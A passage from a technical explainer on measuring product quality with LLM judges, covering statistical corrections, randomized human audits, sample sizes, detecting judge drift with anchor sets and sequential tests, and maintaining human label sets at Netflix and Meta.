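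For example, suppose a product is right 90% of the time, and its judge fails every bad answer plus an equal number of good ones. The agreement rate is also 90%. The judge narrows the search for bad answers to a fifth of the total, but only labels can show that half of that fifth is good. Here ρ² is 0.44, so labels combined with the judge's verdicts are at most as informative as 1.8 times as many labels alone. This factor approaches two as the product improves, if the judge still fails one good answer for every bad one.

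The shop does not meet the condition, because its judge agrees with the truth on 90% of answers while the assistant is right on only 77%. Dorner and colleagues also prove a looser limit for such cases. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system it grades, with ε no greater than 1, the factor is at most 2/ε. The shop's judge makes 1,000 mistakes and the assistant 2,300, so this limit is 4.6, much higher than the actual ceiling of 1.97.

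It will fall further as the team fixes the mistakes the judge can detect. The table shows the earlier case, where the shop fixes those mistakes and leaves the refund answers unchanged.

| | Now | Half of the visible mistakes fixed | All visible mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 77% | 84% | 91% |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ρ² | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| Largest possible gain from the judge | 1.97 times | 1.49 times | 1.00 times |

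In the last column, the only answers that fail are right ones, so the verdicts contain almost no useful information. The plain version of prediction-powered inference would be less precise than the labels alone. The tuned version would set λ close to zero and rely on the labels.

Experiments with 2024 models suggest that gains above two are rare. Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B judge six models on MMLU, and used GPT-4's verdicts on six chatbots from MT-Bench. The possible gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Otherwise it stayed below two, often well below, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it graded.

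Some teams can do better than this. In one MMLU experiment, having the judge report a probability instead of a pass or fail raised the gain for every model, though the gain stayed below two for models about as good as the judge. Larger savings are also possible where checking is much easier than answering, or where a strong judge grades a small, cheap model. The shop could achieve them by giving its judge the current refund policy.

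### Old error rates can fail on a new system

Reusing the 400 labels after the assistant changes can make the estimate less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose the shop releases the fixed assistant, which gives the 14-day deadline, and applies Rogan–Gladen with last month's sensitivity and specificity. The new pass rate is 76%, so the estimate is (0.76 + 0.609 − 1) / 0.596 = 62%. True quality is 86%, so the uncorrected pass rate is 10 points too low and the corrected estimate is 24 points too low.

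The judge hasn't changed, but its error rates have, because it now sees different answers. It fails the 1,000 correct refund answers, which lowers its sensitivity from 0.987 to 0.884. It also no longer passes any wrong answers, so its specificity rises from 0.609 to 1. Ameur and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error:

error = [θ × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / old net detection rate.

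For the shop, this is [0.86 × (0.884 − 0.987) + 0.14 × (0.609 − 1)] / 0.596 = −0.24. Labeling more of the old assistant's answers wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes the team knows the old rates exactly.

Ameur and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of four AI agents whose work differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. The benchmark is semi-synthetic, and they note that a test on real agents with live judges is still needed. They gave the correction the exact average error rates for the calibration data, so any remaining error came from applying those rates to a different agent. The largest bias was 24.5 points, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 1.6% of the time. In 250 runs, the correction never ranked the four agents correctly.

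Measuring error rates separately for each kind of task could help solve this, but it takes many labels. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided agents' work into 48 types by length, subject and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of a new agent's work fell into types with at least five labeled examples of good work and five of bad work. The average error was 18.8 points with 600 labels and still 7.7 points with 4,800.

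Real judges also have unstable error rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives the net detection rates.

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3's answers | On Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
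| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the net detection rate separately for each model, with an interval, before sharing rates between them. A team should not share rates if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero, because a small sample can miss a real difference. This check requires labels for every model, so it brings back much of the labeling that sharing was supposed to avoid.

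### Randomized human audits

Labeling a random sample of each new system's own outputs is safer. For the corrected assistant, 400 new labels would include about 40 right answers that the judge marked wrong and no wrong answers that it marked right. Prediction-powered inference then adds 40/400 to the judge's pass rate of 0.76, which gives 0.86, the true value.

Ameur and colleagues recommend a general form of this *randomized audit*. Each output has a known probability φ of going to a human. A statistical model predicts the label of every output from the verdict and other information, and the estimate is the average over all outputs of

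prediction + (R/φ) × (label − prediction),

where R is 1 if a human labeled the output and 0 if not. With an audit probability of 4%, each labeled answer stands for 25 answers. The average of R/φ is 1, so errors in the predictions cancel out on average. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

On the four-agent benchmark, estimates from randomized audits had a maximum bias below 0.3 points, and their 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. In the simulation with 48 types of work, auditing 12% of the new agent's output kept the average error at about two points. Ameur and colleagues do not report how many labels that 12% required, so their figures do not show which approach needs fewer labels.

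This guarantee holds only if outputs are actually chosen at random and every output has some chance of selection. If people read only the outputs that the judge failed, they will never see the shop's 900 wrong refund dates, and no weighting can correct for that. An audit also shouldn't use an answer's own label when predicting that label. The usual intervals are valid for one look at the data, so a team that checks its results every week needs intervals that account for repeated checks.

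A team may audit some outputs more often than others, as long as it knows each output's probability of being audited. The best probability is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the predicted chance that the output is good, so it is highest for outputs that are hard to predict. This would barely change the shop's audit. About 89% of passing answers are right and 7% of failing ones are, so the formula assigns about 350 of the 400 labels to passing answers and 50 to failing ones, compared with 340 and 60 in a plain random sample. The gain was also small in a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, where the variance under plain random auditing was only 7.7% above the best possible.

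### Can a team manage with fewer labels?

Some methods need fewer new labels because they assume more about the judge. Rogan–Gladen is the simplest of these. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Suppose the shop halves every kind of mistake, including the refund errors. True quality rises to 88.5% and the pass rate to 91.8%, while the judge's error rates stay the same. Rogan–Gladen with the old rates gives the correct 88.5%. Prediction-powered inference with the old gap gives 91.8 − 8 = 83.8%, which is too low because the gap depends on how many answers are wrong. If the shop fixes only the refund answers, the judge's error rates change too, and Rogan–Gladen with the old rates gives a badly wrong estimate. The shop can't tell from the pass rate whether all kinds of mistakes have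 fallen equally or only the refund errors have.

With Rogan–Gladen, a team can also choose how many good and bad examples to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. For the shop's judge, roughly equal numbers work well. With 200 good and 200 bad answers, the standard error falls from 0.022 to 0.018. But finding 200 bad answers by random search would take about 870 labels. Planting errors would avoid that search, but would cover only the kinds of mistake the team foresees.

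Even with unlimited verdicts, Rogan–Gladen can be less precise than labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the method to improve precision, and even higher if most outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

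#### Limiting the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a method for teams with very few labels. It finds the combination of true quality, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the observed labels and verdicts most likely. In a small sample, chance can lead to implausible error rates, so the method allows only values inside 75% intervals calculated from the labeled data.

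The limits introduce a small bias but reduce the variance. The paper tested the method on the errors of a toxic-comment classifier and on unsafe chatbot replies. Mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. Separate estimates for cases where the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30%. If error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more labels.

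Most of the benefit came with small samples. A separate analysis in the paper covers the simpler case in which a team fixes the error rates in advance. If those rates are slightly wrong, collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias, so with enough labels the method without limits becomes more accurate.

#### Borrowing labels from other systems

A team that has fully labeled several older systems may be able to evaluate a new one without labeling any of its outputs. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study mainly from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models, and labeling five of those six sets took about 200 hours.

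The judges were very lenient. Most passed over 96% of valid comments but failed less than 25% of invalid ones, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments were passed by all 14. Jain and colleagues corrected for this with a regression. For each pair of a model and a judge, it relates the pass rate to the model's quality and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, using the formula that Rogan–Gladen solves. The 14 models and 14 judges give 196 pass rates, from which the regression estimates 42 unknowns: the quality of each model and two error rates for each judge. It chooses the values that best fit the pass rates, with a penalty for departing from what the labeled models show.

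With no labeled models, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model made the regression as accurate as the best voting scheme, which rejected a comment if any four judges did. With five labeled models, the error on the remaining model averaged 1.2 points.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks because five of the six labeled models had nearly the same quality, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's quality as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The comparison with the error without labels is also uneven, because that error is the largest across six models, while the error with five labeled models comes from only one model at a time.

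The regression assumes that each judge has the same error rates on every model, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. It may still work well enough for choosing which of several new models to try. But a team should check a random sample of the chosen model's outputs before relying on the regression's estimate for that model.

### Choosing a sample size

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts with n\*, the number of labels a team would need without a judge. For a 95% margin of ± d,

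n\* = θ(1 − θ) × (1.96 / d)².

If a judge grades N outputs, including the ones that people label, Kim's variance formula implies that the team needs

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n\* − ρ²)

labels. As N grows, n falls toward n\*(1 − ρ²), which is Dorner and colleagues' ceiling in another form. In Kim's example, n\* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. With 2,000 verdicts, 65 human reviews are enough, and no number of verdicts can reduce this below 60.

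The shop has 10,000 verdicts a week, a true quality of 77% and a ρ² of 0.49.

| 95% margin | Labels without a judge | Labels with the shop's judge |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 270 | 140 |
| ± 3 points | 760 | 400 |
| ± 2 points | 1,700 | 940 |
| ± 1 point | 6,800 | 5,200 |

The judge reduces the number of labels needed by nearly half in every row but the last. The reduction is smaller there because chance variation in the 10,000 verdicts begins to matter. With unlimited verdicts, 3,450 labels would be enough in that row.

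Comparing two versions takes more labels because both estimates are uncertain. With 400 labels each and similar error rates, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.2 points. That is small enough to detect the nine-point improvement from the corrected refund deadline, but not a gain of two points. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,100 labels per version. Testing both versions on the same questions usually reduces the number of labels needed, because neither version can get easier questions than the other.

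Before labeling, a team has to estimate ρ² from a pilot sample. Kim warns that a pilot that overestimates ρ² leads to too small a sample, and suggests planning with a cautiously low value. If the shop's pilot gave 0.70 when the true value was 0.49, the formula would give about 240 labels for a three-point margin, but the actual margin would be 3.8 points. Planning with ρ² = 0 is always safe, but the team may then collect labels that the judge could have made unnecessary.

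Kim also calculates how much a team can save by reviewing fewer outputs where the judge predicts human ratings well. The saving reached 12.9% when ρ² was 0.8 for one kind of output and 0.1 for another, but was barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. A plain random sample is therefore usually good enough for an overall quality score.

#### Rare errors

When bad answers are rare, a small change in how often the judge fails good ones has a large effect. Suppose only 2% of the shop's answers were bad and the judge's error rates stayed the same. It would catch about 122 of the 200 bad answers but also fail about 127 good ones, so more than half of the answers it failed would be good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* compares the effects of wrong assumptions about the two error rates. At a failure rate of 2%, a one-point mistake about how often the judge fails good answers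 biases the estimate 49 times as much as a one-point mistake about how often it fails bad ones.

A sample large enough to measure overall quality may contain no examples of a rare but serious error. If a mistake occurs in one answer in 1,000, the shop makes it ten times a week, and a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once, a team needs about 3 divided by the error rate, here 3,000 labels. By the same rule, if 400 labels contain no errors of some kind, the rate could still be as high as 3/400 = 0.75%, or 75 answers a week.

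If the judge catches the error, the team can find more examples by auditing failed answers more often. Shared errors are among the 8,500 answers that passed, so the team has to use its knowledge of the business to decide where to look, for example at questions where a mistake could hurt someone or where the rules changed recently. If the shop gets 50 questions a week about recalled products, a 4% audit will include about two of them, and labeling all 50 takes only about 48 more labels. The overall estimate stays unbiased if each of these 50 answers counts once and each answer from the 4% audit of the other questions counts 25 times.

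A targeted sample like this can be very small when the error is common within its topic. If the shop had labeled 20 refund answers on the day the return period changed, it would have found the old deadline in about 18 of them.

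## How can a team tell whether the product or the judge has changed?

Suppose the shop's pass rate rises from 85% to 90% in a week. The assistant may have improved, customers may have asked easier questions, or the judge may have become more lenient. The pass rate alone can't distinguish between these causes. A team could measure how good the answers are now with several hundred new expert labels, but few teams can collect that many whenever the pass rate moves. Checking only whether the judge has changed is much cheaper.

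### Judges that change without notice

Most judges run on another company's servers, and a team calls them by name, but the model behind some names can change. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalog of common faults in software built on LLMs, distinguishes an alias such as "gpt-4o", which can move to a newer model, from a fixed version such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times, according to *Silent Updates* (2026). All nine providers in that survey offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each alias stood for.

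The model can also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried commercial services every hour and looked for shifts in the probabilities they returned. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and 7 providers. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. The changes are unconfirmed because outsiders cannot inspect the servers, and two providers declined to give details.

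A newer version of a judge doesn't necessarily judge better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues compared successive judges on four sets of human-labeled answers, using paired tests that count only the items where exactly one of the two judges is right. Between neighboring releases of MiniMax's M2 series, accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 points, and none of the nine tests found a significant difference. In the Qwen3 family, the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear gain on two of the four sets, and no later step did. The best judge also varied with the data. GLM-5.1 led on two sets, MiniMax-M2.7 on another and Xiaomi's mimo-v2-pro on the last. The tests could have missed small gains and cover only two model families, but the results are a good reason for a team to test an upgrade on its own data.

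Judges with similar accuracy can give very different average scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs grade the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge's average score was 219 points lower than the most lenient judge's. Five pairs of judges were successive models from the same provider.

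| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would see its average fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well as before. The direction of the shift is hard to predict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used machine learning research proposals to test the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5.

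### What an anchor set shows

A team can tell the two explanations apart with an anchor set, because its answers never change. Suppose the shop has 400 old answers with expert labels. It chose to include many known mistakes, so only 154 are right. The judge grades all 400 every week.

| | Number of anchors | Passes last week | Passes this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 154 | 152 | 152 |
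| Wrong answers | 246 | 96 | 120 |
| Total | 400 | 248 (62%) | 272 (68%) |

A better assistant or easier questions cannot affect these 400 answers, so if the rise from 62% to 68% is more than chance, the judge has changed.

To check whether chance explains the change, the shop can count the verdicts that flipped in each direction. Suppose 30 anchors went from fail to pass and 6 went from pass to fail. If the judge were the same and flips were random, both directions would be equally likely, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √36 = 6. The difference here is 24, or four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

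It would be tempting to subtract the six points on the anchors from the five on the dashboard and conclude that the assistant got slightly worse. But the anchors contain far more wrong answers than the shop's normal traffic, and the judge became more lenient only on wrong answers. On the original week's answers, with 77% right, the new judge would show

0.77 × 152/154 + 0.23 × 120/246 = 0.87.

The change in the judge therefore explains about two of the five points. The other three could come from a better assistant, easier questions, or new leniency that the anchors don't capture.

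Zhang and Yang found that anchors can overstate or understate the effect of changing judges. They compared a new judge's effect on 48 anchors with its effect on 220 other proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the other proposals. For GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the others. Anchors are therefore useful for detecting a change in the judge, but they are a poor basis for correcting the dashboard.

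### Monitoring the judge continuously

If a team checks its judge only once a week, a change in the judge could go unnoticed for days. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method that checks the judge throughout the week and attributes a falling score to the judge or the product.

The method adds human-labeled anchors to a system that already monitors the product. A cheap judge scores every new answer, and a strong judge scores a random sample of them. The main monitor combines these scores and raises an alarm if quality appears to have dropped. At regular intervals, the strong judge also scores a random anchor, and a second monitor compares that score with the human label.

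#### The gap and the bet

Scores and labels run from 0 to 1. For each anchor, Li calculates

gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2.

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree, a higher value means the judge is more generous, and a lower value means it is harsher. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor, and the average gap becomes the baseline, which might be 0.55 if the judge is somewhat generous from the start.

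The second monitor works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (baseline − gap),

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler may use past gaps to choose λ but must choose it before seeing the next one, and it can't be large enough to push the total below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the bet is fair and the gambler has no way to make money in the long run. If the judge has become harsher, gaps tend to fall below the baseline and the money grows. Another gambler makes the opposite bet, that the judge has become more lenient.

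With a baseline of 0.55 and λ = 1, a gap of 0.45 multiplies the money by 1.1. If every gap were 0.45, $1 would grow to more than $100 after 49 anchors. Real gaps vary, so the money rises and falls.

#### Why the team can look at any time

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time a team runs it, so running it after every new score makes at least one false alarm more likely.

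The gambler's money doesn't have this problem. Under Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1/c chance of *ever* reaching c dollars. A team can therefore check the total after every anchor and stop whenever it likes. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

One of Li's two datasets has five scoring criteria. For each criterion, one gambler bets on harsher scores and another bets on more lenient ones. The alarm goes off when any of the ten gamblers reaches 100 dollars. Each has at most a 1% chance of doing so if the judge hasn't changed, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long monitoring lasts.

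In simulations with no change, Li's method raised a false alarm in 3% of streams. A conventional z-test on recent anchors, repeated after every new score, raised one in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting change, also kept false alarms low, but it needed extra unchanged data to set its threshold and often missed a small change in the judge.

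#### Deciding what to blame

A harsher judge gives lower scores to new answers as well as to anchors, so it can set off both alarms. Li's rule is as follows:

- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the main alarm, the judge has changed. This waiting period is the *guard window*.
- If the main alarm goes off and the anchors stay quiet throughout the guard window, the product has changed.
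- If neither alarm goes off, the method reports no change.

A drop in the product's quality cannot affect the anchors, so it will rarely lead the team to blame the judge. The team is more likely to blame the product for a change in the judge, which happens if a harsher judge sets off the main alarm and the anchor alarm comes too late. The anchor alarm therefore has to respond to a harsher judge faster than the main alarm does, or at least before the guard window ends.

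Li showed this by artificially lowering the judge's scores by 0.25. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 new answers, the anchor alarm took a median of 420 answers to go off, and the method wrongly blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five new answers, the alarm took 120 answers, and the method never blamed the product. A more powerful main monitor makes the problem worse unless the team also scores anchors more often.

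#### Two real changes of judge

Li then tested two real changes on chatbot answers and on summaries of online posts. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and less frequent scoring, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

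The method never attributed the change to the product in these runs, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the main monitor responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have triggered it.

The second change was a harder test. Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered most scores and could set off both alarms. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the product got worse at the same time. The table shows how often the method correctly reported a change in the judge.

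| Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 answers | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 answers | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The method did better on summaries because the new prompt lowered their scores more, so the anchors reacted sooner. A longer guard window has little downside except delay. At the shop's rate of 10,000 answers a week, 300 answers take about five hours.

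When both alarms go off, the method reports only the change in the judge, even if the product has also got worse, so the team has to recheck the product once it has a judge it can trust. The method also misses some real declines. With an unchanged judge, the main monitor detected a drop in quality in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries.

These results come from simulated streams of 1,200 answers, which Li drew from about 1,500 stored answers per dataset. The 60 runs repeat the same change of judge with different random draws, so they do not show how the method would handle other changes. The drops in product quality were artificial. Li also combined anchors from all topics, which makes it harder to notice when a judge has changed on only one topic, such as refunds.

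### What frozen anchors miss

#### New kinds of input

An unchanged judge can have new error rates when it sees different answers, as the corrected refund answers showed. Old anchors can't reveal this change. If the shop starts selling furniture, the judge may pass most of the wrong assembly instructions, but its verdicts on the anchors will stay the same because none of them mentions furniture.

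In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of judge drift using conversations between customers and online shopping chatbots. The judge scored replies from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity, and the average of three human ratings served as the correct score. The PromptOps system compares the judge's scores with human feedback and periodically rewrites the judge's prompt to bring the two closer.

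The researchers arranged streams of 500 replies so that the mix of good and bad replies changed abruptly after reply 214. The system rewrote the judge's prompt after replies 163 and 265, so the judge was the same just before and just after the change. With GPT-5.4 nano as the judge and one of the rewriting methods, the average error on one type of stream was 0.37 points before the change and 0.66 after it. The judge's scores on an anchor set of old replies would have varied only randomly, because neither the model nor the prompt had changed.

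Rewriting the prompt may have made the judge more fragile. Before the change, the rewritten prompt had less than half the error of the original, but afterwards it did about 12% worse than the original. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the prompt had been fitted too closely to the earlier replies, though they did not test this directly.

Later rewrites helped, but the error was still 0.52 in the last part of the stream. Rewriting the prompt as soon as the average error over 20 replies reached 0.4 worked better, with an error of 0.47 over the whole stream, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But this required an immediate human score for every reply, which no shop would have. The experiment also used only one collection of conversations and three samples of each type of stream. In practice, a team can look for this kind of drift with a rolling sample of new outputs.

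#### Bias that was there from the start

Li's method compares the judge with its own baseline, so it treats any initial bias as normal. Last week the shop's judge passed 96 of the 246 wrong anchors. If it passes the same 96 every week, the alarm will never go off, even though the judge misjudges 39% of the wrong anchors.

The shop's anchors already show this. Only 38.5% of them are right, but the judge passed 62% in the first week. A team should check the size of this gap before it starts monitoring, separately for right and wrong answers. The gap doesn't estimate the judge's bias on the dashboard, because the mix of answers there is different. Like planted errors, anchors also reveal only the mistakes they contain, so if none involves refunds, they won't reveal the judge's error about the 30-day deadline.

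#### Changes that cancel out

A new judge can be stricter on some answers and more lenient on others, with almost no effect on the average. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on those rated highest. The average over the whole set moved by only 0.11, which could have been chance.

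The same problem would arise for a pass/fail judge if a new version passed 20 more anchors that should fail and failed 20 more that should pass. The pass rate would stay at 62%, but the agreement rate would fall by ten points. Counting the flipped verdicts would reveal the change.

### Pinning the judge and replacing it deliberately

A team can avoid many surprises by *pinning* its judge, which means calling a fixed version instead of an alias. It should also record the prompt and parser, because changing either can change the verdicts. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the exact model for as long as it likes.

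A pinned version on someone else's servers is less certain, because it may behave differently under the same name. A team can check for changes by regularly sending it the same few inputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) makes such checks more sensitive by finding inputs whose outputs change strongly when the model changes even slightly. It reports detecting subtle changes at one-thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. These checks need no human labels, but they show only that the model has changed. The team still needs its anchors to find out whether the verdicts got better or worse.

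Providers also retire pinned versions. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, and all 12 of the regular test essays returned errors. A team that waits until then can no longer compare the old judge with its replacement.

#### Running both judges on the same answers

A team can have both versions of the judge grade the same answers while both are available. Since the answers are identical, any systematic difference in the grades comes from the judges. Large differences take few answers to detect. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would reveal each of the four larger shifts in the table at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions would take about 100.

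Zhang and Yang propose asking three questions about a new judge, in this order:

1. *Does it still distinguish good work from bad?* Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a team that read only the comments would have noticed nothing. A team should not use such a judge, at least not with that prompt.
2. *Does it rank the answers differently?* Some reordering happens even when one judge grades the same answers twice, so the team should measure that first. If the new judge reorders them more than this, no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new ranking. The team has to grade the old answers again or keep the old judge.
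3. *Has it only become stricter or more lenient overall?* Then the team can use the anchors to adjust the scores.

Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors are enough to answer these questions for a judge that works properly, if the set deliberately includes both good and bad examples. Borderline results need a larger check. They settled on their thresholds after seeing some of the data, but the same thresholds gave sensible results for two new pairs of judges, from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

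If the shop pinned the old judge and can still use it to grade this week's answers, running both judges also lets it split the rise on its dashboard into the part due to the product and the part due to the judge.

| Answers | Judge | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's | Old | 85% |
| This week's | Old | 88% |
| This week's | New | 90% |

The first change, from 85% to 88%, comes from the answers, and the second comes from the judge. The shop still can't tell from these figures whether the assistant improved or the questions got easier. To find out, it would have to give the old and new assistants the same questions.

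The comparison shows how the judges differ but not which one is right. *ROSE* (2026), which describes an LLM judge for programs that turn questions into database queries, lets a new model replace the current judge only if it agrees better with expert labels on all four measures, including accuracy and Cohen's kappa. Earlier scores remain on record with the name of the model that produced them. If the shop did the same, its dashboard would show the 85% and the 90% as results from two different judges, with the old judge's 88% beside them.

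## How is a body of trusted labels kept sound for months?

The anchor check and the correction of the 85% pass rate both depend on human labels, which become less reliable over time. When the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14, every stored label that accepted a 30-day answer became outdated. New products bring questions that no stored label covers, and raters slowly change how strictly they apply a standard.

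Some teams have few trusted labels to maintain. Of the ten sets of test cases in Wahi's production system, only one produced a numeric score that the team could compare with a human score. Netflix has published a much fuller account of how it collects and renews its labels.

### Netflix's weekly review

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that grade short messages telling viewers why Netflix recommends a title. In the company's experiments, a model wrote hundreds of thousands of different messages a week. Each message had to meet three essential criteria, each with its own judge. If a judge failed a message, the system sent the judge's reason back to the writing model, which could try again up to three times before the system dropped the message. More than 75% of the messages passed.

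Netflix's writing experts first defined the criteria and wrote guidelines for human raters. By the start of the online experiments, the team had about 900 labeled messages from three sources: examples experts wrote to show a known fault, borderline cases written by a model, and ordinary output. About 54% were failures, far more than in normal output, because a team needs many bad examples to measure how well a judge catches them. Agreement on this set is therefore a poor measure of how many bad messages reach viewers.

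Raters wrote down a reason for every failure, and the team used these reasons to tune the judges. A model rewrote a judge's rubric wherever the judge had disagreed with the human label. When the judge and the human had both marked a message as failing, a second model, the meta-judge, checked whether their reasons matched. If they didn't, the case also counted as an error. On one criterion, tuning with labels alone made the judge worse at catching bad messages in every round, while tuning with labels and reasons made it better.

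The meta-judge matched trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons. But comparing two reasons is easier than grading a message. The meta-judge and the judges also come from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes.

During the experiments, raters labeled about 300 new messages each week. The sample contained fixed shares of messages that the system had served unrevised, served after revision or dropped, and the team favored new titles when choosing them. At least three people rated each message, and the team treated the majority label as the truth. It then compared the judge with the individual raters on specificity, sensitivity and agreement about reasons. On each measure, the judge had to score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater, both on the whole sample and on new titles alone.

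A lower score would trigger another round of tuning. Someone would then review the new rubric before it went live, and the team would keep the old one in case it had to go back. In a five-week test with tens of millions of viewers, the judge met the standard on every measure in every weekly sample, so a low score in live use has not yet triggered retuning. Kong and colleagues also note that their experiments lasted months, while the system is meant to handle changes over years.

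The weekly review was still useful because people who read the messages noticed faults that the agreement scores did not show. Some borderline messages passed or failed depending on how confidently the model had phrased them. Other messages compared two stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural settings. Still others met every essential criterion but were confusing or oddly worded.

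Human raters and LLM judges can agree completely on such messages because they follow the same guidelines. A gap in those guidelines can therefore lead both to make the same error. When a pattern recurred, Netflix's experts revised the guidelines and retuned the affected judges.

### A longer record from Meta

Luo and Gao describe judges at Meta that improved a great deal once people began to audit them regularly. Over four audits, the judges' net detection rate for failures of the agent's own ability rose from −0.022 to 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.550. Meta was also revising guidelines, training raters and releasing new judges, so it is unclear from the figures which of these helped most.

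In a daily record for one agent, judges and human reviewers both improved for about four and a half months. Neither improved further over the next ten weeks, and the judge lost about two-fifths of its earlier gain in detecting gaps in merchants' data.

Then the reviewers' labels began to agree completely with the auditors' labels on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from that point as unmeasurable rather than perfect. An audit can measure reviewers' accuracy only if its labels are independent of theirs, and complete agreement could also mean that the two groups were no longer working independently.

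### What 300 labels a week can miss

If an error affects 1% of outputs, a simple random sample of 300 will miss it with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it affects 0.2%, the probability is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. At Netflix's volume, an error rate of 0.2% would mean 200 bad messages in every 100,000.

Labels from several weeks form a larger sample if the team keeps them together. The table gives the chance that this sample still contains no example of an error.

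| Share of outputs with the error | After 1 week | After 5 weeks | After 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.2% | 55% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.05% | 86% | 47% | 14% |

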